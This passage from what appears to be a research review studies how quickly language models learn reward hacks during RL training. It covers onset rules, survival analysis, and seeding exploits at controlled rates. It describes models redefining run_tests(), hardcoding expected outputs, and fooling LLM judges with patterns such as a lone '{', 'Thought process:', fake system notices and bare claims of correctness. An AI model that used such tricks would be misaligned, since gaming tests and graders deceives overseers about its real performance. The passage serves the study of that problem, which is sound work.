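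The published ratios support this account less strongly than the developers claim. The developers compared the three-part format on VerInstruct with the favoured wording on HealthBench at three bonus sizes, measuring the ratio over the first 30 and the first 60 training steps. In five of the six comparisons, the wording had the lower ratio and under this account should have appeared later, but it appeared much earlier. Ratios from different datasets may not be comparable, in which case they can't predict which of two environments a model will hack first. Within each dataset, the 30-step ratio rises as onset gets earlier, but the bonus also grows and could account for both.

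*Exploitability* is how fast the pattern spreads after onset, which the developers link to whether the model can reliably produce it. Varying α from 0.3 to 1.0 helps test this, because a larger bonus makes the pattern more valuable but no easier to write. On HealthBench, the larger bonus moved the onset of the favoured wording from step 133 to step 70. The phrase took 18 to 29 steps to go from 20% to 60% of the top-scoring answers, and it spread most slowly with the smallest bonus. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. So a larger bonus made the exploit appear sooner, but did little to speed up the spread of a pattern that the model had trouble writing.

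GRPO probably contributes to this because it divides by the spread of scores. When the bonus is the main difference between answers, doubling it changes the advantage very little. Varying the size of the bonus should therefore have a smaller effect under GRPO than under a method without that division. CHERRL's onsets also appear to come from one run per setting, and a language model rather than a program assigns the clean score.

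### How hard the honest task is

Making the honest task harder leads models to cheat more, even when they are not being trained. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has standard and hard versions of the same tool-use tasks, with identical exploits. Honest successes took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. Models that hardly ever used an exploit on the standard versions did use them on the hard ones. Roth and colleagues found the same pattern in games with five difficulty levels. In Wordle, for instance, they set the difficulty by the number of guesses allowed.

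These results describe the choices of finished models, so they concern propensity, not how hard each policy is to learn. For a training experiment, they are mainly a warning that swapping in harder problems can raise the exploit's starting frequency as well as making honest reward scarcer. If hacking then appears sooner, either change could be responsible. The experimenter should at least measure the exploit's frequency at each difficulty level before training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that easier problems made hacking rarer and delayed its onset in the overwrite-tests environment, while rewarding honest work in finer steps gave no clear result.

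Prime Intellect avoided the problem by keeping the prompt the same and changing only how the honest task was scored. The planted word was "silver" in every run.

| How the visible score counted the rules | Visible score during training | Steps until half the answers had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule must hold | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
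| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The company thinks honest tasks of middling difficulty delay the exploit most. When the task is too hard, almost every answer gets a visible score of 0, and when it is too easy, almost every answer gets 1. Either way, the planted word is the only thing that distinguishes the answers, so it determines which ones have a positive advantage. At middling difficulty, answers also differ in how many rules they follow, so part of each update trains the model to follow the rules.

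This also explains why adding a rule against the letter "v" increased hacking, even though the hidden word, "silver", breaks that rule. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the visible score stopped improving at a lower level, and after that the hidden word was the easiest remaining source of reward.

The mechanism is convincing, but the table is weak evidence for it. The two middling versions finished 19 steps apart, although their scores covered almost the same range. The slowest of the three extreme versions and the faster middling one are only 7 steps apart, and Prime Intellect reports no repeat runs, so that gap could easily be chance. Small changes in wording also had large effects. In another experiment, telling the 1B model not to write about metals made "silver" take off at step 41 instead of step 64.

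A planted word is also an unusually convenient exploit because it works the same way on every prompt, and the model can add it to an answer that follows all the rules, so learning it doesn't require giving up honest work. Exploits in code are less uniform. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, where reinforcement learning produced hacking less readily than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models don't easily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. So the step counts in Prime Intellect's tables are probably closer to a lower limit on how long an exploit takes to learn than to a typical figure.

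### Whether honest reward comes in steps

Two rows of the "silver" table differ only in whether the reward averages the rules, which gives partial credit, or requires the model to satisfy all of them. The word took 58 steps to reach half the answers with partial credit and 38 without it. Partial credit helped here because the model could almost never satisfy every rule at once, and would otherwise have received no reward for honest effort.

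Partial credit can also slow honest learning. Suppose a partly correct answer starts at a probability of 20% and earns 0.5, a complete answer starts at 1% and earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.11. By the formula above, the partial answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.078, nearly nine times as fast as the complete answer's, which rises at 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.0089. Without partial credit, the partial answer would have a negative advantage and become less common. Shang and colleagues prove that outputs with intermediate rewards can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. They advise against partial credit when the model starts out noticeably more likely to be partly right than fully right.

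Partial credit can even create a new exploit. *Agnostics* (2025), a project on training models to write code in any programming language, tried giving Qwen 3 4B a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without errors but printed the wrong output, and 1 for a fully correct program. The model often wrote that it was producing a "draft", then produced a program that ignored the problem and printed something like "0". An experimenter who planted one exploit and added this kind of partial credit would have two exploits to count, and the second would look like a weak but honest attempt.

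It is therefore simpler to start comparing how hard the honest and gaming policies are to learn with all-or-nothing reward for the honest task, on problems easy enough that the model sometimes solves them. Partial credit is best tested as a separate condition, with the same problems and the same exploit.

### A sweep of exploit frequency against honest difficulty

Prime Intellect varied the word's frequency on a prompt with no rules and the honest score on prompts with rules, so it never tested combinations of the two. A reader could do so in backdoor-ifeval after changing the reward to 1 for an answer that satisfies every rule that counts or contains the planted word, and 0 for any other answer. Both policies would then earn the same reward, and an answer that does both would earn nothing extra.

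The prompt should list the same rules throughout. To set honest difficulty, the experimenter changes which of these rules count, choosing sets that the untrained model satisfies in, say, 30%, 10% and 3% of its answers. To set exploit frequency, the experimenter fine-tunes several copies of the model on equal numbers of its own answers, varying the share that contain the planted word. The aim is for the copies to then produce the word in 5%, 1%, 0.2% and 0.04% of their answers. Measuring the lowest rate to within about 20% requires about 25 occurrences of the word, and so around 60,000 samples, which is practical because the texts are short and the model is very small. The experimenter should also check the honest success rate in each copy, since fine-tuning may have shifted it.

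The first runs reward one policy at a time. Because the prompt never changes, the exploit-only runs don't depend on which rules count, and the honest-only runs can all start from the copy with the rarest word. The twelve combinations therefore need only seven settings, three honest and four gaming. The table below uses invented onsets to show which policy reaches onset first and by how many steps. Onset is the step at which a policy accounts for half of all outputs.

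| Exploit frequency and onset | Honest rate 30%, onset 20 | Honest rate 10%, onset 45 | Honest rate 3%, onset 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, onset 15 | exploit by 5 | exploit by 30 | exploit by 75 |
| 1%, onset 35 | honest by 15 | exploit by 10 | exploit by 55 |
| 0.2%, onset 80 | honest by 60 | honest by 35 | exploit by 10 |
| 0.04%, onset 160 | honest by 140 | honest by 115 | honest by 70 |

In each column, the two policies are learned equally fast at a point between the last "exploit" and the first "honest". Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of exploit frequency puts that point at about 3.3% in the first column, 0.7% in the second and 0.16% in the third. Joining these points gives the line along which the gap in steps is zero. Here, each time honest success becomes about three times rarer, the exploit can become four to five times rarer and still be learned as fast as the honest policy.

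The line can be located only approximately, because onsets vary between repeats of the same training recipe. When Deng and colleagues split ten such repeats into two sets of five, the median onsets differed by about 24% on average. An error of that size in the honest onset of 45 steps would put the middle crossing point anywhere between roughly 0.5% and 1.1%. Five seeds per setting are enough to locate the line within about a factor of two, and extra seeds are most useful in the settings next to it. The order of the problems should be random and drawn from the same distribution in every setting, because Deng and colleagues also found that going from easy problems to hard ones makes hacking worse.

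The second set of runs rewards both policies at once in all twelve combinations. With five seeds each, the whole sweep comes to 95 runs, or about $120 at Prime Intellect's price if each run lasts 200 steps. For each level of honest difficulty, the experimenter looks for the exploit frequency at which the two policies are equally likely to be the first to reach half of the outputs. These frequencies form a second line. If it sits at higher frequencies than the first, competition from the honest policy slows the exploit, and an exploit that is learned faster when rewarded alone can still come second in ordinary training. If it sits at lower frequencies, rewarding both policies helps the exploit, perhaps because the early honest rewards are too scattered to reinforce any one way of answering.

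## Counting training steps until a policy is acquired

A policy's onset is the training step at which its share of outputs first passes a preset threshold. The gap between the honest and gaming policies, measured in training steps, is the difference between their onsets. The size of this gap depends partly on the rule for deciding when a policy has been acquired, and published experiments use several rules.

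### Choosing a rule for onset

Deng and colleagues use an absolute threshold, defining onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. A rule like this is easy to apply to both honest and gaming policies, but they rarely start from the same level. If a model solves 30% of its problems before training and uses the exploit in 0.1% of its answers, the honest policy has to gain 20 percentage points to reach half, while the gaming policy has to gain almost 50.

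A policy may also never reach the threshold. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while hacking levelled off near 65%. With a threshold of 50%, the honest policy would never have reached onset, even though honest solutions dominated early in training. A few pilot runs can show which thresholds both policies reach.

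Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues have their model answer 100 evaluation problems twice. An exploit reaches onset when its share of these 200 outputs is at least five percentage points higher than at step 0. They subtract the starting share so that mistakes the judge already made before training don't count as hacking. This method works well for detecting that training has begun to reinforce an exploit, but less well for comparing policies, because a five-point rise is a modest improvement for honest work that starts at 30% but makes an exploit that starts at 0.1% about fifty times as common.

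Lyu et al. and Beigi et al. also require the share to stay above the threshold at two consecutive evaluations. Suppose an exploit's true rate stays at 10% throughout training. A sample of 200 outputs will show a rate of 15% or more by chance about 1.6% of the time. Over 30 evaluations, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, but the chance of two in a row is below 1%. When Lyu et al. tried looser and stricter rules on the 24 runs with their four main judges, the number of exploits that reached onset ranged from 9 to 12. The extra exploits counted under the looser rules were brief rises of 5 to 13 outputs in 200.

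The threshold can matter far more when a behaviour spreads gradually. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), who developed CHERRL, applied 12 preset pairs of thresholds to each run in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Changing the thresholds moved the onset by only 4 steps for one planted pattern but by 142 for another.

An experimenter who chooses the rule for acquisition after seeing the curves can therefore choose which policy appears easier to learn. Suppose honest work passes 25% of outputs at step 40 and 50% at step 120, while the exploit passes 25% at step 70 and 50% at step 80. The honest policy is 30 steps faster at the 25% threshold but 40 steps slower at the 50% threshold. Reporting both results is informative if the experimenter fixed both thresholds beforehand, because together they show that honest learning starts sooner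 and then slows down.

The evaluation interval and the smoothing leave room for the same kind of choice. With an evaluation every ten steps, an onset recorded at step 60 happened somewhere between steps 50 and 60. Statisticians call this *interval censoring*, which *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) defines as knowing only that an event fell within an interval. Onsets recorded at steps 60 and 70 could be almost 20 steps apart or almost simultaneous. More frequent evaluations narrow the interval but make a false onset more likely to occur by chance, so both policies need the same schedule. Smoothing reduces false onsets but delays detection. If a share rises steadily, the average of the latest 21 steps lags ten steps behind it. An average centred on each step avoids this lag but requires measurements from later steps.

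A reasonable default for comparing honest and gaming policies is to count each as acquired when its rate stays at or above an absolute threshold for two consecutive evaluations. This default uses a threshold that both policies can reach and reports their starting rates next to their onsets.

### Runs that never reach the threshold

Some runs end before onset, which is called *right-censoring*. In Prime Intellect's experiment with planted words, "Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories when training stopped at step 100, so its onset is known only to be later than that. Right-censoring is common even in longer experiments. On hard problems, 9 of the 21 main runs in which Lyu and colleagues had seeded exploits reached step 300 without an onset.

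An unfinished training run may be weak evidence about whether a policy is learnable. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which tests a method for preventing reward hacking, found no hacking in its pilot runs with a learned approval signal. Those pilots lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most used a single seed. The paper points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

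Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset for unfinished runs. This keeps those runs in the data, but averaging the recorded values makes a policy look faster to learn than it is. The same problem arises when researchers measure how long algorithms take to run and stop the slow runs early. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) explains that treating a stopped run as finished biases estimates downwards. Leaving out unfinished runs also biases estimates downwards, because it removes mostly slow runs. *Run2Survive* (2020) describes another common fix, which is to record ten times the time limit for each stopped run, but any filled-in value distorts the data.

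Survival analysis uses what an unfinished run does show, which is that onset had not happened by a certain step. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, estimates the share of runs still without an onset at each step t. *Too much information* (2022), which applies it to programs that solve logic problems, gives the formula:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d<sub>i</sub>/n<sub>i</sub>)

The product includes every step up to t at which at least one run reached onset. Here d<sub>i</sub> is the number of runs that reached onset at that step, and n<sub>i</sub> is the number that were still running and had not reached onset just before that step.

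Suppose an experimenter trains ten models with only honest work rewarded and ten with only the exploit rewarded, planning 200 steps for each and evaluating every ten. These are the invented results:

- Honest onsets: 70, 80, 90, 90, 110, 110, 110, 120, 130 and 150.
- Gaming onsets: 40, 50, 60, 70, 90, 120 and 160. One further run crashed at step 80 without an onset, and two reached step 200 without one.

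The honest onsets average 106 steps. If the experimenter counts the last step of each unfinished gaming run as its onset, the gaming onsets average 107, and the two policies look equally fast to learn. Leaving out the unfinished runs reduces the gaming average to 84. Both gaming averages depend on when the experimenter stops the runs, as well as on the network. If the two longest runs had continued to step 400 without an onset, the first method would have given a gaming average of 147.

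The Kaplan–Meier estimate accounts for the crash by removing that run from the count of runs still under observation. Four of the ten gaming runs reach onset by step 70, so the estimated share of runs without onset is 60%. The crash at step 80 doesn't change that estimate, but it leaves only five runs under observation. When one of them reaches onset at step 90, the estimate falls to 60% × 4/5 = 48%.

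| Step | Honest runs still without onset | Gaming runs still without onset |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 80% |
| 70 | 90% | 60% |
| 90 | 60% | 48% |
| 110 | 30% | 48% |
| 130 | 10% | 36% |
| 150 | 0% | 36% |
| 200 | 0% | 24% |

The median onset is the first step at which the share falls to half or below. It is 110 for the honest policy and 90 for the gaming policy, so a typical gaming run is 20 steps faster. Gaming runs also vary much more. By step 150, every honest run has reached onset, but an estimated 36% of gaming runs have not. The experimenter can't calculate a mean for the gaming policy, because it is unknown when the last runs would have reached onset. *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020) makes the same point about any estimate of this type whose longest observation is unfinished.

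Even the 20-step difference between the medians is uncertain. With ten runs, the range from the second-earliest to the second-latest onset contains the true median about 98% of the time. That range is 80 to 130 steps for the honest policy and 50 to more than 200 steps for the gaming policy.

The method assumes that the reason a run stopped has nothing to do with how close it was to onset. This holds if a power failure stopped the run, but not if the run crashed because the spreading exploit produced strange outputs. The assumption is also doubtful when both policies can earn the reward, because one can take over and prevent the other from spreading. In one analysis, Lyu and colleagues treated each exploit as censored from the moment another exploit reached onset in the same run. This estimates how readily an exploit reaches onset while no other exploit has done so, but not how long it would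 take if only that exploit earned the reward.

### Why identical runs reach onset at different steps

Deng and colleagues collected far more onset data than the other studies. They ran GRPO 325 times with 33 *recipes*, where a recipe is the starting model, the training problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. The runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours and produced more than 19.3 million answers. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. In 305 runs, the model could cheat by redefining `run_tests()`. In the other 20, it could cheat by writing code that handled only the examples in the prompt.

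The starting rate of hacking didn't determine the onset, probably in part because a single rate combines behaviours that spread differently. When the loophole was the examples in the prompt, most early answers that passed only the examples were simply wrong programs. Code that hardcoded the expected outputs was much rarer, but it eventually dominated training. One such program, for a problem about colouring a grid, returned a hardcoded number for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size.

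This doesn't contradict the finding that rarer planted words generally take longer to learn. Prime Intellect varied the word but kept the recipe the same, whereas Deng and colleagues also compared different recipes.

To predict onsets without running the training, they built a simulator, SimHack. It doesn't contain a neural network that writes code. For every training problem, it stores the probabilities that the model's answer will be correct, a hack or something else. One simulated run works as follows:

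1. Sample the untrained model many times on each problem to estimate its starting probabilities.
2. Select the problems that the recipe schedules for the current step, and randomly draw the outcomes of the model's answers from the stored probabilities.
3. Score the outcomes, and compare each score with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does when it calculates advantages.
4. Use these results to update the probabilities for all problems, including those not selected in this step.
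5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of training, and record when hacks first make up half of the outcomes.

The fourth step is the one the simulator has to learn from real runs. For each problem, it tracks how far training has shifted the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack, both relative to "something else". If Δ is one of these shifts and η is the learning rate, then, leaving aside some smoothing, the update is

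Δ<sub>new</sub> = Δ + η(AΔ + b)

The term AΔ strengthens or weakens shifts that have already happened, and b adds new ones. Both A and b depend on the latest outcomes, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on another. Estimating a separate effect for every pair of problems would take too many parameters, so SimHack gives each problem short lists of numbers that describe how strongly it influences others and how strongly others influence it. Deng and colleagues choose the numbers that make the outcomes recorded in the real runs most probable.

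Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all trained with one recipe, and used it to predict eight recipes for the 4B model. For each recipe, they ran 100 simulations and trained ten real models. The simulated medians differed from the real ones by 11.3% on average. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings of the recipes was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. The method saves compute if an experimenter wants to compare many recipes, because the ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single 4B run takes about 49. Estimating the starting probabilities requires additional compute, since they sampled each of 992 problems 1,024 times.

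For comparison, they randomly split the ten real runs of each recipe into halves 100 times and used the median of one half to predict the other's. **The medians of two halves from the same recipe differed by 23.5% on average.** The rank correlation was 0.67. SimHack looks better partly because its median comes from 100 simulated runs, so it has much less random error than a median of five real runs.

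The real variation may be larger than 23.5%. One of the eight recipes, which uses a lower learning rate, shows an error of exactly zero for both methods, as would happen if most of its runs never reached onset and were assigned the last training step as their value. Across the other seven recipes, the difference between the two halves averages about 27% and ranges from 9% to 45%. The simulator's error for those seven is about 13%.

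If honest and gaming onsets both varied this much and the two policies were learned equally fast, five runs of each would typically show one of them ahead by about a quarter. A lead of 10% or 20% from five runs is therefore weak evidence that one policy is easier to learn. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, reducing it from 23.5% to 10% would take about 28 runs of each policy. Deng and colleagues measured this variation only for hacking, and honest onsets may vary less because a model that already solves some problems doesn't depend on a rare success.

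The same caution applies to some results from single runs. Lyu and colleagues took two runs in which an exploit had taken over and repeated them with a rule that rejected that exploit. The first onset came 10 steps later in one and 20 steps later in the other. These delays fit their theory, but they are only one or two evaluation intervals long and could easily be due to chance.

### How the recipe changes the step count

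Deng and colleagues compared eight ways of ordering the same training problems. Four were baselines: random order, easiest first, and the problems with the most hacking before training placed either first or last. The other four were their own designs, which the simulator had predicted would delay hacking. In real training, hacking began on average 96.6% later with these four than with the baselines, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. They didn't report real runs for any designs that had scored poorly in the simulator, so it isn't clear how much of the delay came from the simulator's selection and how much from their own designs. But the result shows that reordering can nearly double the number of steps before hacking begins, without any change to the exploit or the reward.

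Ordering training problems from easy to hard may make hacking start sooner because, as Deng and colleagues suggest, the hardest problems then come late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

More samples per problem also led to earlier onsets, which fits the idea that a model finds a rare exploit sooner if it tries more often. Part of this effect comes from measuring onset in steps. With 16 problems per step, a step contains 256 answers at 16 samples per problem and 1,024 at 64. If the onset moves from step 100 to step 50 when the number of samples rises from 16 to 64, the model has trained for half as many steps but generated twice as many answers. Counting rewarded samples instead of steps avoids some of this ambiguity.

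The learning rate affects the step count even more directly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows in a simplified model that when the learning rate is small, progress depends on the number of steps multiplied by the rate. Deng and colleagues used a rate of 0.00007 in most runs and 0.00003 in some. By this rule, a policy that takes 100 steps at the higher rate would take about 233 at the lower one. This conversion is rough because real training is noisier than the simplified model.

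Their learning rate also falls along a cosine curve during a run, so the planned length of training affects the onset. If the curve ends at zero, the rate at step 150 is about 15% of its peak in a 200-step run and about 70% in a 400-step run. A policy that hasn't reached onset near the end of the shorter run may have stalled because the learning rate is close to zero. A constant learning rate, which Lyu and colleagues used, makes step counts easier to interpret and lets the experimenter extend an unfinished run.

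The number of steps also depends on the model's training history. Beigi and colleagues defined onset as 25% hacks at two consecutive evaluations, and their model first reached it at about step 164. They took a copy from about step 180 and trained it for 80 steps on the gold reward, which reduced hacking to 3%. When they switched back to the flawed tests, the model reached onset again in 22 steps, more than seven times as fast as the first time, with the same exploit and onset rule. This difference is far larger than the variation Deng and colleagues found between sets of five repeats.

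A step count depends on both the policy and the training recipe, including the starting checkpoint. To compare honest and gaming policies, an experimenter should train both with the same recipe, then repeat the comparison with at least one other learning rate and problem order. If the same policy is learned in fewer steps each time, and the gap is larger than the usual variation between repeated runs, the result is less likely to depend on one recipe.

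## Counting rewarded samples under a controlled reward

The number of training steps before a policy becomes common depends on both how often the behaviour earns reward and how much each reward changes the model. Counting rewarded samples separates the two. Suppose an exploit becomes common after 300 rewarded samples in each of two runs, but this takes 50 steps in one run and 200 in the other. Judged by steps alone, the exploit would seem four times harder to learn in the slower run, but the model needed the same number of rewards and earned them less often.

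Like a step count, the number of rewards depends on the learning rate. It also depends on the batch size, because when an update averages over the batch, each answer has less weight in a larger batch. The experimenter therefore keeps the training recipe the same and controls how often the model shows each behaviour and how often the scorer rewards it.

### The wait for the first reward

As before, let p be an exploit's propensity and a the probability that the scorer accepts it. The chance that the first rewarded exploit is answer number n is (1 − pa)<sup>n−1</sup> × pa, which gives the average wait of 1/(pa) samples used earlier. Dividing by N, the number of answers per training step, converts samples into steps:

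expected wait = 1/(N p a) steps

N × p × a is the exploit's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded samples per step. Lyu and colleagues measured a natural exploit rate of about one output in 9,200. With 256 answers per step, that rate gives an exposure of at most 0.028, even if the judge accepts every exploit. At that exposure, the first reward takes 36 steps on average, and a 300-step run produces about eight rewards. When Lyu and colleagues trained an unseeded model against a vulnerable judge, it produced only five exploits in 76,800 answers, and none became common.

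The wait also varies by chance. It will be longer than the average in about 37% of runs, and more than three times the average in about 5%. The formula assumes that p stays constant until the first reward. After that, training raises p and rewards arrive faster. When exposure is well above 1, the first reward usually comes in the first step, so exposure is more useful as the starting rate of reward than for calculating the wait.

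When the reward is for a fixed phrase, the starting rate strongly affects how well a model learns it, as with Prime Intellect's planted words. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a film quotation. Qwen3-1.7B produced it in 0.48% of answers before training and 10.0% afterwards. When fine-tuning first raised the starting rate to 14%, the same training brought it to 98.7%. Qwen2-1.5B rose from 0.31% to only 0.71% without fine-tuning, but from 8% to 92.5% when fine-tuned first. Qwen3-8B, which did not produce the quotation in 10,000 samples, never learned it.

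Clay and colleagues describe the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as having failed to learn, but its rate rose about twentyfold, so it may just have needed more steps. When they rewarded text for how closely it resembled the quotation, the same model reached 48.8%. The waiting-time formula doesn't cover that case, because the model can earn reward long before it produces the full quotation.

### How much each reward counts

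As the formula from Li and colleagues showed, a GRPO reward has more effect when fewer of the other answers to the same prompt earn it. To derive the formula for a group of eight answers that score 1 or 0, let q be the share accepted. The average score is q, and the squared distances from it add up to 8q(1 − q). The standard deviation, which here divides that sum by seven, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted answer scores 1 − q above the average, so its advantage is

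(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

When q is 0.2, the advantage is √3.5, or about 1.87. When q is 0.64, it is about 0.70. These values are typical of the hard and easy problems in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, where vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones early in training. A rewarded exploit therefore has over two and a half times as much effect on the hard problems. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.8 and 0.36, so most of this difference would remain.

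A reward has no effect when all eight answers in its group get the same score. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability of this as q<sup>8</sup> + (1 − q)<sup>8</sup>, where q is now each answer's chance of passing. This is about 66% when q is either 5% or 95%. At 5%, nearly all of these groups contain only failures, so few rewards are affected. At 95%, nearly all of them contain only successes, and about 70% of rewarded answers are in such a group. The advantage of every rewarded answer is therefore worth recording, along with the number of rewards.

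Failed attempts matter too, because training makes them less likely. An attempted exploit scores 1 − q above the group's mean with probability a and q below it with probability 1 − a, so its expected score relative to the mean is a(1 − q) − (1 − a)q = a − q. Lyu and colleagues divide this by √(q(1 − q)) to get the exploit's expected advantage, up to a constant factor. The table shows the result for three acceptance rates.

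| Judge accepts the exploit | Expected advantage, hard problems (q = 0.2) | Expected advantage, easy problems (q = 0.64) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | +0.25 | −0.71 |
| 61% of the time | +1.03 | −0.06 |
| 90% of the time | +1.75 | +0.54 |

An exploit that works 61% of the time should spread on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, where an ordinary answer does slightly better.

### Seeding exploits at controlled rates

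To test whether exposure predicts which exploit a model will learn first, Lyu and colleagues needed to vary propensity separately from acceptance. They used 14 known patterns that fool language-model judges, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", a fake system notice and a bare claim that the answer is correct. For each judge and pattern, they measured acceptance, a, as the share of 471 mathematics problems on which the judge accepted a fixed example of the pattern as the answer.

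To control propensity, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with examples of the patterns. They had reason to expect small doses to be enough, because Khalifa and colleagues had found that fine-tuning data containing about 1% cheats could lead to hacking later. They divided the patterns into three groups, and each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on its group. They then rotated the doses in a Latin square to make three versions of the starting model, so that every pattern had each dose once. A given judge accepts each pattern at the same rate across the three versions, so the judge's flaws can't explain a change in which exploit spreads first.

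Finally, they sampled each version 4,000 times on each set of problems to measure the actual propensities. This requires about 5% as many samples as a full training run. The fine-tuning changed the model substantially, because the patterns together replaced about a quarter of the examples.

There were 36 main runs. Twenty-four of them covered every combination of four judges, three versions of the model, and hard or easy problems. Another nine used three further judges, held back to test whether the results transferred, with all three versions of the model but only hard problems. The last three were controls without seeded patterns. The untrained model solved the hard problems 16.6% of the time and the easy ones 76.1%. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step, and the judge's verdict was the only reward.

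### How well exposure predicts the first exploit

An exploit reached onset in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to do so had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs, the highest propensity in only two, and neither in five. By onset, the first exploits had earned 234 to 804 rewards, at 1.2 to 2.6 times the starting rate, because training was already making them more common. Even so, onset came at close to 280 steps divided by the exposure, as one would expect if the number of rewards needed is roughly constant.

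Exposure has a smaller advantage over acceptance rate in predicting which exploits will ever take hold. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploit that reached onset had a 97% chance of having higher exposure than a randomly chosen one that didn't, and a 94% chance of having a higher acceptance rate. Acceptance rate alone is therefore enough to identify most of the dangerous exploits, but not to predict which will spread first.

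The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how easily it could be exploited. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B graded ordinary answers more accurately than the older model it was built from, with a balanced accuracy of 98% against 93%. But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the older model. On hard problems, exploits took hold in all three runs with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and in one of three with the older model.

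The 12 runs are not fully independent because they started from only three versions of the model. So Lyu and colleagues trained six more, each with two seeded patterns that made up 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose the pairs so that exposure would give a different prediction from either acceptance rate or propensity, and they recorded the predictions before training. The table shows the first run of each pair.

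| Seeded pattern | Propensity (p) | Acceptance (a) | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: appeal to "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| Run 1: bare claim of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
| Run 2: "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| Run 2: "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| Run 3: bare claim of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
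| Run 3: fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

In run 1, the appeal to "advanced algorithms" has an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewarded answers per step. The bare claim of correctness has an exposure of about 1.4, although the judge accepts it more often. Lyu and colleagues used the timing in the main runs to predict that the appeal would reach onset first, at step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153. It did reach onset first, at step 60.

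The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs, and every onset fell within the predicted range. All six onsets came earlier than the central estimate because training increased the rate of reward more than in the main runs. The test covered only clear cases, since Lyu and colleagues required the top exposure to be at least 1.3 times the next highest and discarded four starting models in which the disagreement between exposure and propensity was too uncertain.

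They also repeated four of the main runs with one pattern blocked by a rule. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, and acceptance rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure failed, the fake system notice had the highest exposure but stayed rare. The judge accepted 30% of outputs with the notice and 26% of the model's outputs overall, so using the notice gave almost no advantage. An appeal to "advanced algorithms", which ranked third by exposure, spread instead. Expected advantage explains why the notice didn't spread, but it would also have predicted the wrong exploit, the bare claim of correctness.

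No exploit took hold in any of the 12 runs with easy problems, even though some had exposures as high as 9.4. At that rate, an exploit would earn 800 rewards in about 85 steps, so a fixed number of rewards can't be enough in every setting. Most of the high-exposure patterns worked about as often as an ordinary answer on these problems, so they had little advantage. A pattern that worked 90% of the time should still have gained, but less than a third as fast per attempt as on hard problems, and it might have needed more than 300 steps. The easy and hard problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

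These results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The detectors look for 14 known patterns, and a larger model might find others. Seeding shows what happens once an exploit is common enough to earn regular rewards, but not how often exploits become that common in ordinary training. Some newer judges may also have fewer of these flaws. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two of the 14 patterns on any problem, and the more successful one worked 1.5% of the time.

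### When a second exploit replaces the first

The first exploit to spread did not always last. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the second pattern reached onset 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end of training. The second pattern's initial exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. Across all their experiments, Lyu and colleagues found six runs in which another exploit reached onset after the first, and each time the judge accepted the later exploit more often.

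The expected advantage of an exploit changes as its competitors spread. At the start of run 2 in the table, the judge accepted a little over 20% of all answers, so both "{" and "Thought process:" had a large advantage. The "{" pattern was more common and spread first. Once it made up most of each group, the group's acceptance rate approached 69%. Further "{" answers then had almost no advantage, but "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the time, still scored above the average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares GRPO to natural selection because a type of answer becomes more common when its normalised score is above the average of the current mix.

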